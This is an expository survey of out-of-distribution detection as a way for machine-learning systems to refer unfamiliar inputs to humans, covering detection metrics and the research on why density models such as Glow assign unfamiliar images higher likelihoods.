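# Out-of-distribution detection as a trigger for referring AI decisions to humans

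## Novelty detection as a reason to ask a human

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different statistical distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. Engineers can use it as a safety measure by having the system withhold its answer and leave the decision to a person when an input is too unlike the training data. Papers call this handover deferral, escalation, asking for help or referral. Self-driving cars are a common example. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a driving system that issues an alert and returns control to the driver when it meets a scene or object absent from its training and cannot make a safe decision.

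The arrangement is a loop. An input arrives, and a detector gives it a novelty score, a number that is higher the less familiar the input is. The system compares the score with a threshold. At or below the threshold the model's answer stands; above it, the case goes to a human, and the loop starts again with the next input. Write $x$ for the input, $h(x)$ for the model's answer, $s(x)$ for the novelty score and $\tau$ for the threshold. The whole system $m$ is then

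$m(x) = h(x)$ if $s(x) \le \tau$, and $m(x) = \varnothing$ if $s(x) > \tau$,

where $\varnothing$ means that the model gives no answer. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, survey systems of this form.

A network trained to find pneumonia on one hospital's chest X-rays may later receive images from another hospital or a new machine, with different contrast, sharpness and framing. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured how a change of hospital affects performance. They used the AUROC, here the chance that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher pneumonia score than a random one without. A network trained at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York reached 0.802 on new images from Mount Sinai and 0.717 on images from the US National Institutes of Health.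 On images from Indiana, the drop was not statistically significant.

A change of scanner can do more damage than that. In *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation*, a classifier of tissue slides was tested on images from a scanner it had not been trained on. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.71 to 0.39 for moderately abnormal tissue and from 0.44 to 0.14 for severely abnormal tissue. But a new scanner does not always cause errors. The tumour-outlining model in *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* kept its average overlap with the reference outlines between 82.9% and 84.6% across five scanners. A detector that flagged every slide from an unfamiliar scanner would have sent pathologists many slides that this model handles well.

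### Why a separate detector

A trained classifier has no built-in way to decline to answer. Its last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into percentages that add up to 100. For example, the logits for pneumonia, fluid and clear might be 2, 1 and 0. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, which gives 67%, 24% and 9%. If the first logit rises from 2 to 4, pneumonia rises to 94%. The three classes share the full 100% whatever the image shows, so there is no percentage for "none of these".

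Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* describes a medical case in which researchers gave a chest X-ray classifier a picture of a foot. The classifier returned "No finding", the answer least likely to prompt a second look. The researchers' detector flagged the image because three of its four measures were out of range, though any one would have been enough. One of the three was the classifier's highest probability, which was 0.541, below the minimum of 0.768 that the researchers had set for familiar images.

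Designers can write rules for awkward cases when only a few things can go wrong and they know them all. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, give the example of a robot helicopter with a hard-coded sequence that makes it climb whenever it is too close to the ground. For a system that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, they judge it unlikely that anyone could write a rule against every failure. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, add that designers may not fully know the environment in which the system will run. Their example is a traffic-sign reader built for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions it was built for, while a rare European sign is within them but may have appeared in too few training images for the reader to learn it.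 A novelty detector is an attempt to catch both kinds of sign without designers having to list them in advance.

Novelty is only one reason to withhold an answer. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish it from ambiguity, where the model has plenty of similar examples but they support different answers, or where the model is too simple to fit them. More data of the same kind will not necessarily resolve ambiguity. A detector that works independently of the model, which they call a separated rejector, typically handles only novelty because it can only compare an input with the training set. Engineers can add it to any existing model, and it is clear afterwards why the system did or did not answer. But it often rejects less accurately than a detector that uses the model's output, because it has no information about where the model tends to err. Many detectors therefore use the model's internals.

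Amodei and colleagues call asking a human a natural response to an unfamiliar input, but they note that it may be unclear what to ask when the output is complicated, and that there may be no time to ask in an emergency. They add that the system needs something safe to do while it waits.

### Kinds of shift

A model learns from pairs of an input $x$ and a correct answer $y$. After training, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, can change, and so can which answer is correct for a given input, $p(y \mid x)$.

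In covariate shift, the inputs look different but each keeps its right answer, so $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ does not. Hodge and colleagues mention a vision model that trains on daytime images and then works at night. The hospital's new X-ray machine is another case. In semantic shift, the model receives new kinds of input for which none of its known answers is right. Yang and colleagues imagine a food classifier whose users upload selfies; the pneumonia network might receive an X-ray showing a lung disease that is not among its classes. In concept shift, the inputs look the same but the right answer changes. For example, a hospital might revise its guidelines so that a small shadow on the lung that used to need no action now calls for a follow-up scan. A detector that works from the image alone will give that X-ray the same score before and after the revision, so it cannot flag the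 change.

Yang and colleagues observe that researchers mostly expect models to cope with covariate shift, and reserve detection for semantic shift, where the model should make no prediction. In use, it can be hard to tell which kind of shift has occurred. Amodei and colleagues point out that nobody can test the assumption of pure covariate shift on the new inputs, because their correct answers are missing. If the assumption is wrong, the model may fail without warning.

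Researchers also grade unfamiliar inputs by how far they lie from the training data. An image of a foot is far OOD for a chest X-ray classifier because almost everything in the image is different. A chest X-ray showing an unlisted disease is near OOD because most of the image is familiar and only the signs of the disease are new. Near cases are usually harder to catch. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a program to label the parts of speech in Wall Street Journal articles, then measured how well its confidence separated newspaper text from other writing. The AUROC, which would be 0.5 for guessing, was 0.80 for tweets and 0.61 for weblogs, whose style is closer to newspaper prose.

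### What goes into the score

Logits are one of three things that a novelty score can be based on. For instance, if the model's highest probability is low, that can count as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

Likelihood comes from a model of the data themselves. The model assigns a density to every possible input, high where training examples are concentrated and low where there were few or none, and an input's likelihood is the density at that point. Likelihood is a density rather than a probability, so one has to add it up over a region of inputs to get a probability, just as one adds up population density over a district to get the number of residents. A detector built on likelihood flags inputs where the density is low.

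A network converts each input into a list of numbers, called features, on the way to its answer. Detectors usually take these features from the last hidden layer and can measure how far a new input's features are from those of the training inputs. Two inputs can look very different and still have nearly the same features, which are what the network uses to produce its answer. A detector that relies on this distance can therefore detect an unusual input only if the features capture what is unusual about it.

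### Measuring a detector

Take ten inputs, five familiar and five OOD, with novelty scores from 0 to 100.

| Source | Novelty scores |
|---|---|
| Familiar | 10, 20, 30, 40, 70 |
| OOD | 35, 60, 80, 90, 95 |

With a threshold of 50, the detector flags one of the five familiar inputs, the 70, so the false positive rate is 20%. It also flags four of the five OOD inputs, so recall is 80%. At a threshold of 33, it flags all five OOD inputs but also two familiar ones, which raises recall to 100% and the false positive rate to 40%. At 75, it flags no familiar inputs, but recall falls to 60%.

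The AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the share of pairs, each made up of one OOD input and one familiar input, in which the OOD input has the higher score. Five inputs of each kind make 25 pairs. The OOD input with a score of 35 scores higher than three familiar inputs, the one with 60 scores higher than four, and those with 80, 90 and 95 score higher than all five. The OOD input therefore has the higher score in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88.

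FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. With only five familiar inputs, all five have to pass, so the threshold must be 70. The OOD inputs that scored 35 and 60 also pass, so FPR@95 is 40%. The name is confusing because "positive" here means "accepted as familiar", the reverse of its meaning in the false positive rate above. A lower FPR@95 is better. The detector in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) cut it from 34.7% to 4.3%.

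None of these numbers reflects how rare the unfamiliar cases are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that the AUROC is not ideal when one group is much larger than the other. In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors on a model, already in clinical use, that outlines the liver on CT scans. They set the thresholds on scans from 400 patients and tested them on scans from 400 others, where human readers judged 13 outlines to be failures. A detector based on the highest softmax probability caught 54% of the failures. The best detector, which measures how much the outlines from five trained versions of the model disagree, caught all 13 and wrongly flagged 12% of the good outlines, or about 46 scans. A reviewer would therefore open about 59 scans to find the 13 failures, which may still be worthwhile compared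 with checking all 400.

### Anomaly detection and the early history

Anomaly detection is related to OOD detection but is older and broader. Yang and colleagues define it as finding whatever deviates from a predefined "normal", such as a defective part on an assembly line. It treats the normal cases as a single group and need not distinguish between them. OOD detection usually protects a model with another task. The pneumonia network, for example, has to keep sorting familiar X-rays correctly while the detector picks out the strange ones. Researchers use the terms loosely, though, and Hodge and colleagues include anomaly detection in OOD detection.

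Classifiers that may decline to answer have been studied since at least 1970, when, according to Hendrickx and colleagues, Chow and Hellman worked on them. In 1992 Smyth and Mellstrom's *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis* used density estimates to reject kinds of fault on which a classifier had not trained, and tested the method on a NASA diagnosis task. Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) argued that novel inputs are an important source of error in industrial networks, and tested a measure of novelty on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. Later authors credit Bishop with the general method of fitting a density model to the training inputs and refusing to predict where the density is low. In *Neural Networks* (1995), Bishop described the already established reject option, using the example of medical images referred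 to a human expert. An image was referred when it was ambiguous, meaning that its largest class probability fell below a threshold. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues listed robustness to distributional shift among five practical problems in AI safety. They wanted models that often do well on new data and that, when they do badly, can recognise it and act cautiously or seek human input. The same year, Hendrycks and Gimpel published a baseline that used only the classifier's highest softmax probability. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Bishop's method still had support at a workshop panel in 2017. A year later, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, by Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, found that modern density models assigned higher likelihood to some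 unfamiliar images than to their own training data.

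## Density models and the likelihood of an input

Bishop's method of refusing to predict where the training data are sparse requires a model that gives the density at any input. Researchers usually train such a model by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting its parameters $\theta$ until the training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ have the highest possible density. Training looks for the $\theta$ that maximises

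$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(x_n; \theta)$.

Suppose the training inputs are 4, 5 and 6 and the model is a bell curve. Maximum likelihood gives a mean of 5 and a variance of 2/3. The density is then 0.49 at 5 and 0.000003 at 9. A detector can use the negative log-likelihood, $-\log p(x; \theta)$, as its novelty score, which is much higher for 9 than for any of the training inputs.

The density has to add up to 1 over all possible inputs, so training can raise it around the training examples only by lowering it elsewhere, which is why researchers expected unfamiliar inputs to get low likelihoods. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proves that likelihood is the best possible detector if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the space of inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li,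 Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a detector needs the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$. The numerator is how likely an unfamiliar source is to produce the input, and if it is the same everywhere, only $p(x)$ matters. But real unfamiliar images are not spread evenly, since almost every possible combination of pixels looks like static.

### Flows and other density models

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all, and a single bell curve describes such data badly. A normalising flow is an invertible neural network $f$ that converts an image $x$ into a list of numbers $z$ of the same length. Training pushes these lists towards a standard Gaussian, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. The change-of-variables formula then gives the log-likelihood of the image:

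$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$.

The first term is the log density of $z$ under the Gaussian. The second term, the volume term, accounts for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. For example, in one dimension, $f(x) = 2x$ spreads the inputs over twice the length, so the density at $x$ is twice the density at $z$.

Autoregressive models, such as PixelCNN, predict each pixel from the ones before it and multiply the predicted probabilities to get an exact likelihood for the image. Variational autoencoders compress an image into a code and learn to rebuild the image from it, which gives an approximate likelihood.

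### House numbers and photographs

Nalisnick and colleagues trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then computed its likelihoods for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They also trained Glow on FashionMNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing, and computed its likelihoods for the handwritten digits in MNIST. They reported the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a more likely image.

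| Glow trained on | Its training images | Its test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

In both cases the unfamiliar images have higher likelihoods than the familiar ones. The CIFAR-10 gap of 1.075 bits per dimension comes to about 3,300 bits over 3,072 dimensions. Each bit doubles the density, so a typical house number has a density roughly $10^{994}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 test image. The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods lay higher, so the gap was not caused by a few extreme images. A system that referred low-likelihood inputs to a person would refer images of the kinds it was trained on, such as dogs and trucks, and process the house numbers without referral.

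The same happened with a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder. A Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, also gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to faces. One trained on ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN and, by a modest margin, to CIFAR-10 than to ImageNet images. Averaging five separately trained Glows made almost no difference, and stopping the training early would not have helped, because the house numbers had higher likelihoods throughout training.

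The effect is not symmetric. A Glow trained on SVHN correctly gives CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than house numbers, and one trained on MNIST correctly ranks clothing below digits. The CIFAR-10 model also gives images of random noise such low likelihoods, at 15.773 bits per dimension, that a detector would catch them easily. But it gives an image of one uniform grey a very high likelihood, at only 0.589 bits per dimension, far less than any of the averages in the table.

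### Variance and curvature

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the volume term was the cause. In the ordinary Glow, house numbers scored slightly lower than photographs on the Gaussian term, as they should, but so much higher on the volume term that their total was higher. The researchers then trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. House numbers still had the higher likelihood, so the volume term could not be the whole cause.

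For this constant-volume flow they derived an approximate explanation. They expanded the log-likelihood to second order around the average image, which is roughly the same for both collections. If $q$ is the unfamiliar distribution and $p^*$ the training distribution, the difference in average log-likelihood is then about

$\frac{1}{2} \mathrm{Tr}\left\{ \nabla^2 \log p(x_0) \, (\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*}) \right\}$,

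where $x_0$ is the average image, $\Sigma$ stands for the variances and covariances of the pixels, and $\nabla^2 \log p$ is the curvature of the log-likelihood. In a constant-volume flow the curvature is negative whatever the parameters, as at the top of a hill. Images that stay closer to the average therefore score higher. House numbers do stay closer: their variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The derivation also explains why an ensemble of models did not help. As a further check, the researchers moved the pixel values of images towards mid-grey, which lowers the variance, and the likelihoods rose.

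A later experiment counts against variance as the general explanation. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, added a little random noise to the house-number images. This raised their pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below the 0.06262 of CIFAR-10. If variance explained the ranking, the house numbers should still have had higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 images, but their likelihoods fell below. The experiment used an ordinary Glow model, not the constant-volume kind for which the derivation holds exactly. But ordinary flows are the ones people use, and for them something other than variance must determine the ranking.

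### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Noise makes pixels harder to predict from the pixels beside them, and Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, argue that flows rely on exactly this kind of prediction. Glow and similar flows consist of coupling layers. Each layer splits the image into two parts, $a$ and $b$. It leaves $a$ as it is and uses it to turn $b$ into a new value $b'$:

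$b' = e^{s(a)} \, (b + t(a))$.

Here a small network computes the shift $t$ and the scale $s$. The volume term is the sum of the scales, so large scales raise the likelihood. But they also magnify whatever is left after the shift, and large values of $z$ have low density under the Gaussian. Large scales therefore raise the overall likelihood only if the shift almost cancels $b$, which requires predicting those pixels accurately. When the two parts alternate like the squares of a chessboard, the easiest way to predict a pixel is to copy its neighbours. This works for nearly any image with smooth patches, whatever it depicts.

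Kirichenko and colleagues examined a flow trained on images of clothing and found that it predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well, although it had never trained on digits. They also found that when each layer had to predict one half of the image from the other, early layers encoded information about one half in the other, and later layers decoded it. The flow could then reconstruct half a digit that it could not otherwise have predicted.

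If this is the cause, making such copying harder should improve detection. The researchers put a narrow bottleneck inside the network that computes the shift and scale. The flow trained on clothing then gave clothing a higher likelihood than digits. The flow trained on faces also improved, but it still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

They also replaced the pixels with features from EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet. Flows trained on the features of house numbers or faces separated those images from the other collections with an AUROC close to 1. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC was 0.73, which is far better than on pixels but would still cause many mistakes. Each image had 1,792 features, more than half the original number of values, so the number of dimensions alone cannot explain the failure on pixels.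 The improvement depends on a second network already trained to recognise objects.

### Entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, argue that likelihood could mislead even if the model were perfect. They split the average log-likelihood of data from a distribution $Q$ under a model $P_\theta$ into two parts:

$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P_\theta) - \mathbb{H}[Q]$.

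The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far $Q$ is from the model, which is what a detector should respond to. The entropy $\mathbb{H}[Q]$ measures how varied the data from $Q$ are and does not depend on the model. For a given divergence, more varied data therefore get lower likelihoods on average.

Even a perfect density model can assign a higher average log-likelihood to an unfamiliar source than to the source it models. For example, one source might produce a plain grey image 1% of the time and each of 990 different photographs 0.1% of the time, while a second source produces only the grey image. A perfect model of the first source gives the second an average log-likelihood of −6.6 bits, all from the divergence between the two sources, because a source with one possible output has zero entropy. It gives the first source −9.9 bits, all from that source's entropy.

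This fits the direction of the failures, since house numbers are less varied than photographs of animals and vehicles, and digits are less varied than clothing. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the two parts on real images, because entropy is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. They also note a problem with their account. In the example, the first source sometimes produces the grey image, but CIFAR-10's source may never produce a house number. If so, a perfect model would give house numbers zero density, the divergence would be infinite and detection would be easy. Actual models give house numbers high density, so a poor fit must be at least part of the cause.

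### The typical set

A model can give house numbers high density without generating any, because the probability of sampling from a region depends on its volume as well as its density. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is an example. Its density is highest at the origin, and at distance $r$ the log density is $r^2/2$ lower. But the squared distance of a sample from the origin is the sum of 3,072 squared numbers, each of which averages 1, so samples lie near distance $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$, and nearly all fall between 53 and 58. The log density there is about 1,536 nats lower than at the origin (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, about 1.44 bits). Samples almost never land near the origin because the volume there is so small. Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by $2^{3072}$.

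The typical set is the region where nearly all of a distribution's samples fall. Formally, it contains the outcomes whose negative log-likelihood is close to the distribution's entropy. Several researchers have suggested that house numbers lie outside the typical set of a model trained on CIFAR-10 despite their high density, just as the origin of a high-dimensional Gaussian has the highest density but almost no samples near it. On this view, the model is right to give house numbers high density, but high density doesn't show that an input is familiar. A detector should therefore flag likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low, as typicality tests do.

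Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject this explanation. The explanation requires that the true source of CIFAR-10 images could produce house numbers, however rarely. If so, the two collections overlap and no detector could separate them perfectly. A wrong model could also be a better detector than the true one. To show this, they treated a trained Glow as the true source, drew 40,000 images from it and partly trained a second Glow on them. The second model described the source imperfectly, but it separated celebrity faces from the source's images with an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.96 for the source itself.

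They also question why the typical set should define what is familiar. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time and is tossed 1,000 times, the most probable single sequence is 1,000 heads, but the typical set excludes it and contains sequences with about 750 heads. Replacing one of those sequences with the all-heads sequence gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable, so small size and high probability are not enough to single out the typical set.

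Li and colleagues raise a related difficulty with the Gaussian. The origin is atypical in its distance from the centre but perfectly typical in the average of its 3,072 coordinates, which is close to 0 for nearly every sample. Someone has to choose which property counts, because the Gaussian does not determine it.

### Estimation error and intrinsic dimension

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models misestimate the density of house-number images. They would not expect CIFAR-10's source to produce a house number even with unlimited samples, so the true density of such images should be zero. They acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption, but they show that a small error is enough to produce the failure.

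Suppose there are a million possible photographs, all equally likely, and 10,000 images of house numbers that never occur. A perfect model gives each photograph a probability of one in a million. A slightly wrong model moves 1% of the total probability from the photographs to the house numbers and divides it equally among them. Each photograph now has a probability of 0.99 in a million and each house number 1 in a million, so every house number is more likely than any photograph. Only one in a hundred generated images is a house number, and the average log-likelihood of the photographs has dropped by 0.01 nats. With 100 possible house numbers instead of 10,000, moving 0.01% of the probability would have the same effect, and the loss would be about 0.0001 nats. Maximum likelihood hardly penalises such an error, and a person who inspected the generated images would probably miss it.

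Experiments support the idea that a better solution exists and ordinary training does not find it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows to raise the likelihood of one collection of images and lower that of another, and the flows separated the two. Zhang and colleagues did the same with PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model, and the familiar images kept their high likelihoods. However, this method works only for unfamiliar images that the engineers already have, and a novelty detector is supposed to work without them.

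Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, describe such an error geometrically. The intrinsic dimension of a set of images is the number of independent ways an image can vary and still belong to the set. A circle drawn on a page has intrinsic dimension 1, although the page has two dimensions. Simple images can vary in fewer ways than complex ones, so they fill less space.

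Suppose a model of three-dimensional data puts 99.9% of its probability on a thin sheet, representing familiar data, and 0.1% on a thread some distance away, representing unfamiliar data. The sheet has a spread of 1 in two directions and 0.0001 in the third, while the thread has a spread of 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in the other two. The density at the middle of the thread is then ten times the density at the middle of the sheet, although only one sample in a thousand comes from the thread.

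This also explains the asymmetry. If the thread were the familiar data and the sheet the unfamiliar data, a high density all over the sheet would use up a lot of probability, and the model would start to generate points from the sheet, which training would penalise heavily. The explanation also fits well with Kamkari and colleagues' observation that a flow trained on clothing gave lower likelihoods to the images it generated than to handwritten digits.

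The geometry explains how a model can fit its training data and still make this error, but not why the error occurs with house numbers in particular. Kamkari and colleagues attribute that to the pixel correlations that Kirichenko and colleagues found. Together, the two accounts explain more of the evidence than variance does, and neither requires CIFAR-10's source to produce house numbers.

### Newer models

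Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images step by step and can generate new images by starting from pure noise. They produce far better images than the flows of 2018, and researchers can compute likelihoods from them with a version of the change-of-variables formula. Kamkari and colleagues found that diffusion models fail in the same way as flows, with a model trained on clothing giving handwritten digits higher likelihoods than clothing.

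Li and colleagues tested the Diffusion Transformer, a large image generator trained on ImageNet, using its training loss to approximate the likelihood. This method detected photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection reasonably well, but failed badly on close-up pictures of textures such as stripes. When the researchers added noise to the texture images, the model often restored them accurately even though it had not trained on them.

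A better density model is not necessarily a better detector. Among flows of different sizes trained on faces, those that assigned the highest likelihoods to faces were not the best at detecting CIFAR-10 images. A deliberately simplified density model of ImageNet features fitted the familiar data worse than the original model but detected unfamiliar classes better.

One problem is that a density model reflects how common every feature is in the training data, including features that do not matter to the user. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that tracks breeds would score every dog as much more novel than any cat, even if the user only wants to detect animals that are neither dogs nor cats.

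Lu and colleagues compared a wider range of models, including Glow, PixelCNN++, a diffusion model and iGPT, which generates images the way a language model generates text. Within CIFAR-10, these four gave higher density to simpler images. DINOv2, a network trained to represent images rather than generate them, showed this pattern on the larger images of ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. The researchers measured an image's complexity by the size of its compressed JPEG file. The rank correlation between density and simplicity, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for the diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT.

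Lu and colleagues then retrained three of the models on only the tenth of the training images with the lowest density, which were the most complex. The new models still ranked simple images highest, and their rankings correlated with the original ones at 0.80 to 1.00. Even training on a single complex image reproduced most of the ranking for Glow and iGPT, though not for PixelCNN++. An untrained Glow showed some of the preference for simple images, with a correlation of 0.48, while the other two showed almost none. Nothing in a single complex image favors simple ones, so the preference must come from the networks and how they learn. Lu and colleagues do not claim to know why it arises. They describe a similar pattern in language models, where highly likely strings can be repetitive and nearly meaningless. This matters for detectors based on perplexity, the usual likelihood measure for text.

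The problem also affects medical signals. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports tests on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The researchers distorted the recordings by resampling them, which smoothed the signals. The distorted recordings got higher likelihoods than the originals, and the most distorted got the highest. Segments with flat channels also scored high. A detector that flags inputs below a likelihood threshold would accept recordings that had lost much of their signal.

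Likelihood has worked better where the model represents the properties that matter. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) describes a diffusion model trained on the structures of complexes, which are molecules bound together. Across eight datasets, the model assigned lower likelihoods to complexes that were less similar to the training data by independent biological measures. The errors of GEMS, a separate prediction model trained on the same data, rose steeply where the likelihood was low. For a referral system, this is more useful than a high AUROC because it links the novelty score to the mistakes that a person would be asked to prevent.

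Another option is to estimate the likelihood of the input and the model's answer together. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) left trucks out of the CIFAR-10 training data and used a diffusion model to estimate the likelihood of each image together with the label a classifier predicted for it. In one example, the classifier confidently mislabelled a truck, but the likelihood was much lower than for images it had confidently labelled correctly.

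Other researchers use diffusion models without computing a likelihood. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add different amounts of noise to an image, use the model to remove it, and compare the noisy and cleaned versions on measures including pixel differences, structure and texture. With ImageNet as the familiar data, their method had an average AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for the best classifier-based detector they tested. With CIFAR-10 it reached 0.83, slightly below the 0.84 of a detector that measures distance in a classifier's feature space. The method also takes more computation, because the diffusion model has to process every input at many noise levels, while most classifier-based detectors need a single pass.

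## Likelihood ratios, complexity corrections and typicality tests

A low density does not by itself show that an input came from elsewhere, because an unfamiliar source might produce it even more rarely. Write $R(x)$ for the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, which compares the two sources, and $\alpha$ for the share of all inputs that come from the unfamiliar one. Bayes' rule then gives

$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \dfrac{\alpha R(x)}{\alpha R(x) + 1 - \alpha}$.

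If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, an input with a likelihood ratio of 1 has a 1% chance of being one of them. A ratio of 100 raises the chance to 50%, and a ratio of 1,000 raises it to 91%. The density $p(x)$ affects this chance only through the ratio.

The probability rises with $R(x)$ whatever $\alpha$ is, so a threshold on the ratio is equivalent to a threshold on the probability. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), no detector with the same false positive rate has a higher recall than one that flags the inputs with the highest ratios. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) concludes from this that the ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC.

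Zhang and Wischik show how density can mislead with an example that needs no neural network. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar inputs follow a much narrower one with the same mean. If the narrow curve has a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly all the unfamiliar inputs fall close to 0, where the familiar density is highest, so under that density they have a higher average likelihood than the familiar inputs. The ratio of unfamiliar to familiar density is 10 at 0 and practically zero at 1, so a detector based on this ratio correctly flags inputs near 0. Zhang and Wischik accept low density as a reasonable test for outliers, but point out that an unfamiliar source may not produce any outliers.

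Li and colleagues use two normal curves of equal width, with familiar inputs centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs centred on 2. The ratio of unfamiliar to familiar density is $e^{2x-2}$, which increases with $x$. A perfect model of the familiar data scores inputs by their distance from 0, so it gives −2 and 2 the same score, although the unfamiliar density is about 3,000 times higher at 2 than at −2. Its AUROC is 0.86. A model wrongly centred on −10 fits the familiar data very badly, but distance from −10 increases with $x$ across the data, as the ratio does. Its AUROC is 0.92, the best any detector could achieve. It does this well only because its error happens to be in the right direction. If the unfamiliar inputs were centred on −2 instead, the same model would have an AUROC of 0.08.

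### Changing the coordinates

Densities also depend on the coordinates engineers choose for recording the data. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, propose that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, a detector should give the same result after any continuous, reversible change of coordinates. Such a change loses no information, but it stretches some regions and squeezes others, which changes their densities.

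Suppose a factory cuts square tiles with sides of up to 1 metre, and the density of side length $x$ is $2x$, so larger tiles are more common. An unfamiliar factory cuts all side lengths equally often. Inspectors could record each tile's side, its area or, if they care about stiffness, the fourth power of its side. The table compares tiles with sides of 0.9 metres and 0.1 metres.

| Recorded quantity | Density, large tile | Density, small tile | Ratio, large tile | Ratio, small tile |
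|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 5 |
| Area | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 5 |
| Fourth power of side | 0.62 | 50 | 0.56 | 5 |

A density detector rates the small tile as more novel if the inspectors record sides, scores the two tiles equally if they record areas, and rates the large tile as more novel if they record fourth powers. The ratio stays the same because the change of coordinates multiplies both densities at each tile by the same factor, which cancels.

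Le Lan and Dinh prove that changing a single coordinate can give the points almost any desired densities. Typicality tests are vulnerable too, because every point is perfectly typical when the density is the same everywhere. Converting the data to a standard form such as a Gaussian does not help, because in two or more dimensions there is always a change of coordinates that swaps the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

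These constructions are artificial, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely design features to defeat a detector. They respond that ordinary pixel values already depend on camera sensors, processing and resizing, which nobody chose with anomaly detection in mind. In one of their examples, an image consists almost entirely of slightly varying blacks, with about one white pixel in a thousand and one dark grey pixel in ten thousand. Most people would call the white pixels anomalous, but a perfect density model flags only the dark grey ones. This is because the blacks are spread over a thousand times as many colours as the whites, so black and white pixels have the same density.

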